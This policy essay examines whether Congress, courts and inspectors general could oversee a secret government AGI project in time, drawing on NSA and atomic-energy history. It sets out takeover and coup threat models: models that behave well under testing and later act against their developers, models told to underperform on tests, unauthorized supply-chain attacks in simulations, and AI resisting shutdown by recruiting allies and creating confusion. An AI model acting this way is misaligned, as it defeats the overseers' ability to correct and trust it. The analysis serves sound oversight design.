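Secret agencies have moved fast too. Within 23 days of the September 11 attacks, President Bush had signed an order authorizing the NSA to intercept communications without warrants. Congress therefore has some experience of catching up after a crisis. But the NSA program changed fairly little after it began. When The New York Times described it four years later, the NSA was still doing much of what Bush had first authorized, so judges and legislators could deal with the practice they had read about. An AGI project might have gone through several generations of models in that time, and an exposé of the first would be mostly out of date.

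AI progress is also limited by data centers, which take months or years to build, and by experiments, which take time to run however clever the researcher is. If writing code takes up half of a researcher's time, even instant coding can only double their output. Limits like these have held back many technologies that looked unstoppable. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or sharp fall in returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration.

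According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), bottlenecks might slow AI so much that existing governments adapt without much difficulty, or progress might be so rapid that the first project to build AGI gains an overwhelming lead unless others check it quickly. A government could take control of a private company with such a lead, but no higher authority could do the same to a project that the government itself runs, so it matters more that the project's overseers are not years behind.

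Institutions also have bottlenecks, which would slow the overseers more than the project. The project could give its researchers AI tools in an afternoon, but a committee hiring a machine learning expert would have to wait for the expert's security clearance. Congress also passes most budgets once a year at best.

Overseers could use AI to catch up. It can already search more records than any staff could read, and Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models scored 65% on a set of ordinary tasks from their research group, Epoch, such as planning research projects. That is good enough to save a committee's staff a lot of time, though someone would still have to find the mistakes. The models that exaggerated their findings in Epoch's training test might also exaggerate in a report to a senator.

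AI would save time mostly on reading and analysis. Suppose an inquiry takes 16 months, as the Church Committee's did, and staff spend half of that going through documents. If AI did the reading instantly, the inquiry would still take eight months, because witnesses, lawyers and votes would take as long as before. Faster reading also would not shorten the years that passed before anyone knew there was something to investigate.

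### Which pace oversight has to match

Overseers could review large training runs, which would be far easier than following research day by day. Each run ties up much of a project's computing power for weeks or months, so the project can start only a few each year. If the law required outside approval for each one, overseers would have only a handful of decisions to make, and a month's review would add little to the schedule.

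*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that technical experts on a civilian board, with legal authority from Congress, vote at set points in a government project. They would vote before a training run began, when the main training ended, before staff used the model internally, and whenever the project wanted to give the model access to more systems, data or computing power. Each time, the technical team would have to show that it was safe to go on, and approval would take a supermajority.

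Outside reviewers have worked at roughly this speed. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to test whether the model might dramatically speed up AI research. It used five tasks and called the evaluation preliminary. Such a review is limited, but it comes early enough to inform a decision. METR's more thorough review of Anthropic's July models came out almost four months after the date it assessed.

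Overseers would find it harder to keep up with decisions about permissions. An engineer can give a model access to a new database in minutes, and a busy project might make hundreds of such changes a day. A committee could not approve them all, but it could decide in advance which ones need its approval, such as connecting a model to the internet or letting it alter its own training program, and leave the rest to the project. The committee would need to revise this list regularly, because a permission that is harmless for one model may be dangerous for a more capable one.

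In an emergency, overseers have only hours to respond. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, with a written justification due within the hour and any credible threat taken to the board within several more. She admits that this would also let a saboteur cause delays, so she would require senior approval for longer pauses. Her model for the warnings is CRITIC, the system that intelligence agencies use to send urgent messages to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. The government has therefore known for decades how to send urgent warnings quickly. But CRITIC serves the executive branch, and an AGI project could likewise warn the president within an hour while Congress found out months later.

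Some changes happen without any single decision that someone could review. The News International reports that the share of Google's code changes written mostly by AI rose from about 44% in April 2026 to 91% in September, though about 88% of changes still needed human guidance or contributions. Nobody had to approve a plan to hand the coding over to AI. If a national project's researchers came to rely on its models in the same way, an approval given in the spring could be badly out of date by the fall.

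The pace of progress determines how long an approval stays valid. The Pentagon reports on its special access programs once a year. If capability doubled every three months, it would grow 16-fold between reports. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests quarterly reports inside the project, with an extra report whenever a model shows a listed capability or its effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) grows by a set factor. She found factors of two, four and six in the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A sixfold trigger would produce a report every 31 months if effective compute doubled every year, and every eight months if it doubled every three months. Reports triggered this way would become more frequent as research sped up, but overseers would be relying on the project to measure its own progress.

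A trigger also needs someone to recognize that a model has reached it. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is twofold acceleration caused by AI. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the speed-up had passed two. In early November the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's findings that it already had.

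The surveillance court reviewed the NSA's phone records program every 90 days, often enough to keep up with even something that doubles every three months, but frequent reviews don't help when each one repeats the same mistake.

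## Whether mistakes could still be corrected

From 1967 to 1973 the NSA searched the international messages it intercepted for the names of Americans on a "watch list", some of them opponents of the Vietnam War. On October 1, 1973, Attorney General Elliot Richardson wrote to the agency's director, General Lew Allen, asking him to stop passing the results to the FBI and the Secret Service. Allen replied three days later that he had given the order. It had taken six years for someone with authority to object, but a letter was then enough to end the sharing. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), a record of the Church Committee's hearings on the NSA, includes both letters as exhibits.

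The correction lesson is based on cases like this one. It assumes that when the truth comes out, somebody still has the power to stop the program, and that the program will obey. Nobody had much reason to doubt this about the NSA, because it could not have paid its staff for long against the will of Congress and the president. An AGI project might build something that could resist both.

### Why AGI might be different

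The ways to stop a program are to order it to end, cut off its funding, dismiss or arrest the people responsible, or switch off its machines. Each depends on people to carry it out, and fails against an opponent who can hide from those people or overpower them.

The argument against relying on correction is that an AGI project might give a few officials, a government, or the AI itself the ability to resist it, and that this could happen before any outsider knew. Intelligence agencies' mistakes have usually taken years to be exposed, while AI models improve in months. If both claims are right, overseers who wait for an exposure may no longer have the power to act, so at least some oversight would have to come earlier.

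Later oversight would still have some use, because an official who expects an investigation in five years has a reason to behave well today. But that reason is weakest for the most dangerous people, those who expect to be beyond the reach of investigators by then.

### Losing control of the AI

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave three public lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of an AI takeover: AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

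A project could reach that point gradually. Its engineers might train a model whose aims differ from the ones they intended. If the model recognizes when they are testing it and behaves well, they might give it more computing power and connect it to more systems. By the time it acts against them, it may be running on machines they don't control, or managing systems that the government can't do without. Christiano said that AI systems already adjust their behavior to what they think an evaluator is looking for.

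The expert in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) also described how such a system could resist a shutdown without weapons. It could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government took dramatic steps to regain control, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the problem was the AI itself or a government or technology company abusing AI.

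A classified project would make that kind of confusion especially easy to create. If people learned in the same week that the government had secretly built an AGI and was shutting down data centers because of it, many would suspect the government of lying, and they would have some grounds for suspicion.

The evidence that models might behave this way is still thin. In September the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorization in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Models therefore sometimes do harmful things nobody asked for, but resisting people who are trying to switch them off would take much more than that. METR's reviewers thought in October that the models they had assessed were probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

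### Seizure of power by a few people

Even a perfectly obedient AI could leave no one able to correct its owners. In their paper on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and that a few people could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in hacking, weapons design, persuasion and political strategy.

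They might simply ask for this access. A company's chief executive could demand an unrestricted, unmonitored model to work faster, and a president could demand one for national security. They could then hide how capable it was. When the paper came out in April 2025, no rule required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do, and leaders could tell a model loyal to them to do badly on tests. Leaders of a classified project would have less need for deception, because the law would already forbid staff to reveal the model's abilities.

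Forethought describes several ways to turn such access into power. In one fictional case, a president with the best hacking tools breaks into the military's autonomous weapons, disables some, and uses the rest to impose martial law. In another, a head of state who has brought AI development under a new agency uses it to win elections by a landslide and to choose which opponents to prosecute. He then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign country, and invokes emergency powers. Congress or a court could object at many points in the second story, but every step before the cyberattack would look like ordinary politics.

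Control of a small part of the armed forces might be enough for a coup. According to the paper, there were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other units from intervening.

Most of the governments that came out of those coups eventually fell or changed, because their leaders depended on supporters who could turn on them. The paper argues that a ruler with loyal AI could replace even close allies and perhaps stay in power indefinitely. This is the most speculative part of the argument, since nobody has ever ruled that way and AI systems have faults of their own. But even a dictatorship that lasted only ten years could defeat American oversight, because that would be long enough to replace the judges and investigators who might have corrected it.

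A single national project would add to the danger because the government and the military would rely on one supplier, so one flaw or hidden loyalty could affect everything they used.

### Dominance by one country

The philosopher William MacAskill, at Forethought, has explored a different possibility, in which the first AGI project becomes something like a world government. Whoever builds an AGI has to decide whose instructions it follows when its rules are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then have the final say over that AGI and the systems it builds. If AI then improved itself very quickly, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other country. The project might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm rival militaries without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building a comparable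 system.

Congress might keep control of the project in this case, but foreigners would lose the power to correct it. They have done more to correct American intelligence agencies than Americans tend to remember. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence for the CIA's kidnapping of a cleric in Milan. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Poland had helped the CIA run a secret prison. A government that could disarm all the others could ignore such rulings entirely.

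The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, yet it did not come to dominate the world. During those years, communists took over Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. This precedent is only partly reassuring about AGI, because the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and owning a bomb does little to help a country design the next one, whereas an AGI that could do AI research would help its owners extend their lead.

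Other countries might also respond in time. MacAskill grants that they could threaten war, or refuse to supply parts needed to make advanced chips, unless they got a copy of the model. Such pressure could correct a mistake, but it would be extremely dangerous and would work only if those countries knew how far the project had got. Secrecy could therefore let the project get past the stage at which threats would work.

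### What a long delay would cost

When overseers are slow to stop ordinary surveillance, the harm is roughly proportional to the delay. If they take four years to stop an illegal wiretap, the victim loses four years of privacy, and then the tapping ends. If a practice might become impossible to stop, however, every month of delay makes that outcome more likely.

Suppose a project lets one official use its best model without monitoring. Let h be the chance in any year that this leads to a point of no return, and let L be the number of years before outsiders stop it. The chance that they are too late is

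1 − (1 − h)^L

If h is 5%, the chance is about 18% with a lag of four years and about 0.4% with a lag of one month. The 5% is only illustrative, and nobody knows the real figure. Four years is slightly less than the press took to reveal the NSA's warrantless interceptions.

| Yearly chance (all invented) | Lag of one month | Lag of four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 18% |
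| 50% | 5.6% | 94% |

Shortening the lag from four years to a month cuts the risk more than fortyfold, whether the yearly chance is 1% or 5%. The proportional cut depends much less on the invented yearly chance than the risk itself does. People who disagree about how dangerous the project is could therefore still agree that faster oversight would make it a good deal safer.

The formula assumes that the danger stays constant, but it might not. If it grew with the model's abilities, from 1% in the first year to 2%, 4% and then 8%, the total over four years would be about 14%, with more than half coming from the final year. An overseer who caught up after three years would still avoid most of the danger. But if the danger came from a single act, such as connecting a model to the controls of the military's drones, it could all come on the first day. A one-month lag would then be no better than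 a four-year one, and only requiring approval beforehand would help.

### Frank Church's abyss

People worried about a point of no return long before anyone was close to building AGI. Senator Frank Church gave the best-known warning on NBCUniversal's *Meet the press. August 17, 1975* (1975), while he was leading the Senate's investigation of the intelligence agencies. He described the government's ability to intercept messages, without naming the NSA. Common Dreams (2013) quotes him as saying that this ability could at any time "be turned around on the American people". If a dictator ever took charge, he said, there would be "no way to fight back", because the government could learn of any attempt to organize resistance, however private. He wanted the agencies kept under the law and proper supervision so that the country would never cross "the abyss from which there is no return".

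At the committee's first public hearing on the NSA that October, deputy chairman John Tower, a Republican from Texas, said that an exhaustive investigation had found only two major abuses in 23 years and that both had ended. He thought a public hearing put a vital source of intelligence at risk for no good purpose. Church had already answered this kind of reasoning in his opening statement by pointing out that the NSA had monitored some Americans' overseas communications before the White House considered a plan for wider domestic spying in 1970, and had continued after the White House revoked the plan.

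Tower judged the agency by its record, while Church looked at what it was capable of doing. Tower's approach works reasonably well for abuses that someone can stop, because a good record is evidence that the controls work. It works badly for a point of no return, because a project could have a perfect record until it crossed one.

The United States has not fallen into Church's abyss, even though the NSA can now collect far more than it could in 1975. The reforms that followed his investigation may be part of the reason. Church probably also overestimated what a government can do by surveillance alone. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informants to watch a country of 16 million. On October 9 of that year, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The police and soldiers waiting for them did not open fire, and the Berlin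 Wall opened a month later.

The East German government knew a great deal about its opponents and fell anyway, because it needed people who were willing to use force against them. Its fall is a good reason to doubt that surveillance alone can make a government impossible to remove. It is much less reassuring about AGI, which might replace police and soldiers as well as informants.

### Harm that nobody undid

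The agencies have also done harm that exposure did not repair. In 1953 the CIA and British intelligence helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. He spent three years in prison and the rest of his life under house arrest, and the shah ruled until the revolution of 1979. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright admitted in 2000 that the United States had played a significant role in the coup. By then Mossadegh had been dead for 33 years, and nobody could restore the government the coup had removed.

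The same was true of some Americans. In a speech that the Zinn Education Project quotes, Church said that people not even suspected of a crime had been "harassed" and "discredited", and sometimes endangered. Frank Olson, an Army scientist, fell to his death from a hotel window in 1953, nine days after a CIA officer secretly gave him LSD. His family learned about the drug in 1975, and Congress voted them $750,000 the following year.

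These cases show that correction has always been incomplete, but not that overseers had lost the power to correct mistakes. After newspapers revealed in 1974 that the CIA had worked to undermine Chile's elected president, Salvador Allende, Congress required the president to approve covert actions personally and report them. This requirement could not bring back Allende, who had died in a military coup in 1973, or the more than 3,000 people whom the dictatorship that followed killed or made disappear, but it changed how later presidents could order such operations.

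The Senate had earlier chances to object. *Church Committee Created*, a history of how the investigation began, recounts that when J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, heard about the CIA's work against Allende, he said he disapproved of meddling in elections but called it "a long-continued practice". When the CIA's director offered in 1973 to brief Senator John Stennis on a major operation, Stennis told him to go ahead with the operation and said he didn't want to know about it. Both senators could have challenged the agency. The power to correct an AGI project would likewise do little good if the people who held it preferred not to use it.

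Iranians and Chileans, though, had little power to correct their own governments for many years. Chile's military rulers dissolved Congress, and the courts stayed open but seldom challenged them. Iran kept its parliament and courts, but the shah came to dominate both. Irreversibility of this sort is therefore not quite as new as the argument about AGI suggests, although it would be new for the American overseers to be in the same position.

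### The case that people would respond in time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such fears come from a misunderstanding of how technology spreads. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because organizations had to reorganize their work around them. They expect the same of AI, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. A company that wants to put AI in charge of something dangerous has to show that the system works, and gathering that evidence from real-world use takes time.

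They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. A very capable model has little power if its owners give it few permissions, monitor what it does and keep a way to cut it off. Engineers already use such methods to control other complicated machines. On this view, people don't have to give an AI perfect values as long as they avoid handing over control, and they would have many chances to notice if they were handing it over.

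A classified project is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will spread slowly. Slow spread depends on customers, regulators, insurers and courts, most of whom would have no contact with a secret project. An official could also give a model power over a military system in one decision, without waiting for an industry to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor recognized that military AI might be different and left it out of their analysis, partly because its capabilities are classified.

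In late 2025 they published a list of points on which they agreed with Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who expect AI to change the world far sooner. Both groups said that a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improved itself out of public view, would be bad and that governments should watch for it. Their general argument also counts against centralizing AI, since they think a society is more resilient when many people can use it and defend themselves with it. So even the best-known skeptics of sudden AI takeover would have reason to object to a single secret project.

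Rivals may catch up quickly too, which would make exclusive access harder to keep. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 hacking tests, open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models. The gap later narrowed, but the institute warns that open models may not match the best models' more recent jumps.

A lead of several months could also be a larger advantage than it sounds if AI progresses quickly, so overseers could take less comfort from knowing that rivals are only a few months behind. If capability doubled every 12 months, a lead of 6 to 10 months would mean 1.4 to 1.8 times the capability of rivals. If it doubled every three months, the same lead would mean 4 to 10 times.

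### Christiano's warning

Christiano told his audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He put the chance at roughly 50% if AI development continued as fast as possible. His forecast for the next year alone was about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A 50% chance over three years would be about 21% a year if the risk were constant, so he apparently expects most of the danger to come after the first year.

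His warning deserves attention because he has worked on the problem for years, and his seat on the board of a foundation tied to a leading developer gives him no obvious reason to exaggerate. But it rests on a personal estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, since there are no past AI takeovers to count and no accepted theory for calculating the odds. They are right that nobody should treat his coin-flip estimate as a fact, and the same objection applies to anyone who is sure the chance is close to zero.

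Christiano's remarks about timing matter more for overseers than his percentages do. He described how AI might go from moderate effects to superhuman abilities in a few months, and said it may already be true that "our brakes are not good enough." By brakes he meant the ability of companies and governments to slow development once they see warning signs. He wants developers to stop training larger models until they have built that ability.

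He also worries that the United States might decide that further development was unsafe only after a rival had obtained the technology. Officials would then have to either continue with something they considered dangerous or stop while the other country went on. Gibbs reports that he thinks this is one of the most likely ways for things to go extremely badly. Congress would still have full legal power to halt a national project, but it might not dare to use it.

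### The cyber tests of December 2026

On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* gave evidence about hacking, one of the abilities that matter most to these arguments. Hacking could help an AI escape its developers, or help a small group take over a government's weapons and communications.

Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the institute took five months to design, build and secure. The institute worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier networks of this kind contained a weak path for the models to find, but the designers of Zero Energy did not deliberately include one.

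OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a typical success took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests.

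Progress had been very fast. In the spring the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a much easier, poorly defended network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra about seven months later, in November. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. If specialists who build such tests can misjudge the next few months by that much, a congressional committee is unlikely to predict them better.

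Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes two limits on the results. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The sample is also small. The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but a model with a 78% success rate would still have about a 5% chance of doing that.

Real systems can be harder. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on finding new flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones, and none in the top category, Elite. OpenAI counts a model as "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended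 targets when given only a general goal. The British institute said its results supported a Critical rating for both Astra models. A model can meet the second condition and still fail against some of the hardest targets.

The institute also ran the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. This makes the results less informative about what a criminal could do with the public version, but more informative about a classified project, whose leaders could use the model without those safeguards.

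However, the institute's test ended once the models had broken in. To escape correction, an AI or a group of officials would have to keep control of important systems while their owners tried to disconnect them, rebuild them from backups and arrest anyone involved. No owners fought back in the test, so it didn't measure how long a model could keep control of a network against them.

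## Which oversight tools would still work

If a secret project might become impossible to stop, its overseers need powers they can use before that happens. Congress, the courts and inspectors general already have powers over secret programs, but each power works only under certain conditions, and an AGI project would meet some of those conditions much better than others.

| Tool | What it needs | Would an AGI project supply it? |
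|---|---|---|
| Briefings to a few legislators | Candid officials, and listeners who can judge and act on what they hear | Only if legislators can bring experts |
| Committee investigation | A reason to start, documents, witnesses and time | Plenty of records, but fewer witnesses and little time |
| Control of funds | Money that the project needs and only Congress can provide | Yes while it is buying chips, much less afterward |
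| Inspectors general | Independence, access and technical skill | Some access, but little of the rest |
| Advance court approval | A distinct act to approve and a legal standard | For some uses of a model, but not for training it |
| Protected reporting by staff | People who know, protection, and someone to tell who can act | A few people, with patchy protection |

### How the existing tools would fare

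Officials could easily brief eight legislators on an AGI project, but people can't always agree afterward on what such a briefing contained. In 2009, Nancy Pelosi and the CIA disagreed about whether the agency had told her in 2002 that it was already waterboarding prisoners. When Senator Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney with his doubts about the NSA's program, he kept a sealed copy in his committee's secure offices as a record. Congress could fix part of this problem with little effort by letting each legislator bring a cleared machine learning expert and requiring officials to leave written test results.

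A committee investigation goes much deeper, but the executive branch controls the evidence. When Senate staff began investigating the CIA's detention program in 2009, the agency made them read its documents, more than six million pages, on computers in a building it had leased in Virginia. CIA employees later searched the committee's side of that network, and the agency's director apologized in 2014. The staff took almost four years to finish their report, and the committee took two more to publish a summary. An AGI project's logs could be better evidence than anything those investigators had, provided a copy went to machines Congress controlled, but the committee would still need a reason to start looking.

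Control of funds is Congress's strongest power, because a project this large can't buy its equipment without an appropriation. That power weakens once the chips are in place. Google's Omaha site, for example, cost about $9 billion by Epoch AI's estimate. Electricity to run its computers at their full 237 megawatts for a year would cost about $145 million, assuming $70 per megawatt-hour, which is less than 2% of the cost of the site. Staff would add to that, but an agency with a budget of tens of billions could probably find the money elsewhere for a while, unless Congress had explicitly banned the spending. A committee that wants to use funding to restrain the project should therefore attach its conditions before the project buys anything.

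The Pentagon's written rules give internal overseers broad access. FAS's *DoD* (2017) describes an April 2017 directive that gives the department's senior intelligence oversight official "complete and unrestricted access" to information on its intelligence work, including special access programs. Oversight officials must review any allegation of impropriety and report quarterly. But the directive covers only intelligence activities, so a project to build a general-purpose model might fall outside it. The Pentagon also wrote the directive itself and can withdraw it.

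Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the Pentagon's inspector general or the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, would have the expertise to judge an AGI project's safety. She suggests a special inspector general for the project, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. Such an office could hire people with that expertise, but inspectors general can only investigate and recommend, not order anyone to stop.

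Judges could approve some uses of a model in advance, such as searching Americans' private messages, because they already apply a legal standard to searches. They have no standard for approving a training run, since probable cause concerns what someone has probably done, not what a new model might do. Congress could write a new standard, but judges would then have to decide an engineering question using the project's own evidence. The surveillance court relied on the NSA's own description of its phone records system and approved the system about ten times before learning that the description was wrong.

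Whistleblowers need someone to report to who has the power to act, and proposals to protect them often neglect this. Inspectors general can't halt the work, and the few legislators with a right to know about a waived program may not understand the complaint. Stronger protection for whistleblowers would achieve little unless Congress also created an office that could understand their reports and act on them.

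### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress once gave a single committee most of what these tools lack, to oversee an earlier secret technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear weapons under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five of each from the same party.

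The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed" of its activities. In 1954 Congress extended that duty to the Defense Department's atomic work, and required every other agency to hand over any information on atomic energy that the committee requested. Congress later used the same phrase for the intelligence committees, but their right to information depends on whether an activity counts as intelligence, whereas the joint committee's right covered atomic energy work in any department. A similar right for AGI would end the uncertainty over whether the intelligence, armed services or energy committees should hear about a project.

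The committee could also write laws, which joint committees normally can't do. The same 18 people handled atomic energy bills for both chambers, and from 1963 the commission needed them to write a law authorizing its entire budget. They had a professional staff with clearances, and several members stayed long enough to become experts. Chet Holifield, a Democrat from California, served from 1946 to 1974.

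In December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. They found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a lone American sentry with a rifle. The members recommended better controls, and weapons engineers showed that electronic locks were feasible. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered such locks for nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. The committee had obtained a remedy for a technical weakness in a secret program in about 18 months, without a leak or scandal. This is the best evidence that legislators can oversee a dangerous technology if they have access and expert help.

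The committee had a legal right to information, but it still had to enforce that right. In 1956 the commission's safety advisers doubted that a reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The commission offered the committee the advisers' report only on condition that it stay confidential. The committee refused the condition, and the commission approved construction anyway. The following year the committee got a law passed that gave the advisers a statutory role and made their reports on reactors public. Without the power to write laws, the committee might only have been able to complain.

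The main weakness of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was that it wanted the program to grow. Senator Brien McMahon, who led it in the early 1950s, pressed for the hydrogen bomb and a far larger stockpile. Members backed a nuclear-powered bomber that cost about $1 billion before Kennedy canceled it in 1961. In a 1963 book about the committee, Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal argued that it had taken over much of the executive branch's role in making atomic policy. Legislators who have helped choose a program have a stake in defending it. When engineers and environmental groups began to question the safety of civilian reactors, many critics saw the committee as the industry's ally.

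In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, so that one agency regulated reactors and another developed nuclear technology. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy still handled both regulation and development for Congress. Several of its senior members retired, other committees wanted its jurisdiction, and in 1977 Congress took away its legislative powers and then abolished it.

An AGI committee would be under at least as much pressure to promote its program, since officials would keep telling it that China was close behind. Term limits would help, but they would also remove members just as they had learned the subject. A better solution might be to apply the 1974 split to Congress, with one committee to authorize and fund the project and another that had the same access but no part in directing it.

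### Designs for an AGI project

Hastings-Woodhouse would build much of the oversight into the project itself. Her seven safety features are fast reporting of dangers, rules for pausing, a board with binding authority, separate teams for auditing and for estimating risk, a division that tracks rivals and plans for crises, research on verifying international agreements, and a plan that limits how far AI may take over the project's research.

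Reports triggered by growth in effective compute would arrive even if nobody had noticed a problem, which is useful because new abilities can surprise a model's developers. The proposal would also set the thresholds for reporting well below those for pausing, so that leaders have some warning before they must stop the work.

To pass a checkpoint, the engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it is safe to go on. This would shift the burden of proof to the project, which could not continue until it had met it. Under current law, overseers who want to stop a secret program need evidence that something is wrong, and they usually have to get it from the program.

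Hastings-Woodhouse borrows the appointment rules for her proposed board from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The existing board can only make recommendations, but she wants hers to have binding power, more like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors.

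So far Congress has made the opposite choice for secret nuclear work, giving commercial power plants a regulator but most weapons sites only an advisory safety board. Even an advisory board can meet resistance, as it did in 2018, when the Energy Department issued an order restricting the board's access to its sites and staff. The next year Congress strengthened the board's legal right to that access.

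Staff who disagreed with a decision could take the dispute to a panel outside their chain of command, and a surrogate could speak for them to keep them anonymous. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses similar panels. Anonymity would be hard to preserve in a project where only 50 people knew enough to object.

The design mainly addresses unsafe models. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety, leaves strategy to others, and treats the concentration of power in such a project as outside her scope. Her board could approve a perfectly obedient model without considering what the president planned to do with it.

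Forethought focuses on that danger. It proposes that agencies log all their use of AI, and that the law treat the logs as federal records, which officials may not destroy at will. Software would automatically flag suspicious behavior to a court or a congressional committee. For military systems, Forethought suggests considering limits on how much autonomous force one person can command, and rules that require several people to authorize an action.

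Logs would be the most valuable of these, but government contracts often require AI companies to keep no data. Designating logs as federal records also doesn't guarantee that they survive. In 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of its interrogations, and prosecutors charged no one for it. Keeping a second copy outside the project's control would protect the logs better than federal record status.

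Automatic alerts could also overwhelm the people who received them. Anthropic's search for security incidents covered about 481 million records. If a project had that many records and its software flagged only one in 100,000, it would generate about 4,800 alerts. Ten staff who each checked 20 a day would need almost five weeks to check them all. A person or another AI would have to sort the alerts first, and whoever sorted them would decide what the committee saw.

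Forethought also wants the GAO to be better able to audit AI in national security. The GAO is part of Congress, and its head serves a single 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. A president therefore can't dismiss the head of the GAO as easily as an inspector general. But the GAO has had trouble getting access to secret agencies. It stopped auditing the CIA in 1962 because the agency would not give it enough access. Congress would have to write the auditors' access into the law that created an AGI project.

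A government AI project will probably begin in a crisis, when officials tend to use whatever plan is at hand. Forethought therefore wants a plan designed to prevent coups written beforehand. It would spread power across several bodies, require outside audits, keep any one company from controlling the whole system, and include sunset clauses, which end a program's legal authority on a fixed date unless Congress renews it.

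A sunset clause matters more because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't overturn an executive decision by a vote of one chamber. To stop a project that the president supports, Congress must normally pass a law and then override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber. If the project's authority expires every two years, the president needs Congress's agreement to continue it, and a majority in either chamber can refuse.

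Both designs need legislation. Forethought points out that Congress passes few laws but must pass military and intelligence bills every year, and that adding provisions to those is easier. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which gives its leaders a political reason to examine a Republican president's use of AI.

### The bills before Congress

None of the three main frontier AI bills before Congress in December 2026 is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

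The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Hastings-Woodhouse wants. On November 19, its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline proposing civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A later discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are released or used internally. Hashim and colleagues report that the government could also make a company "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

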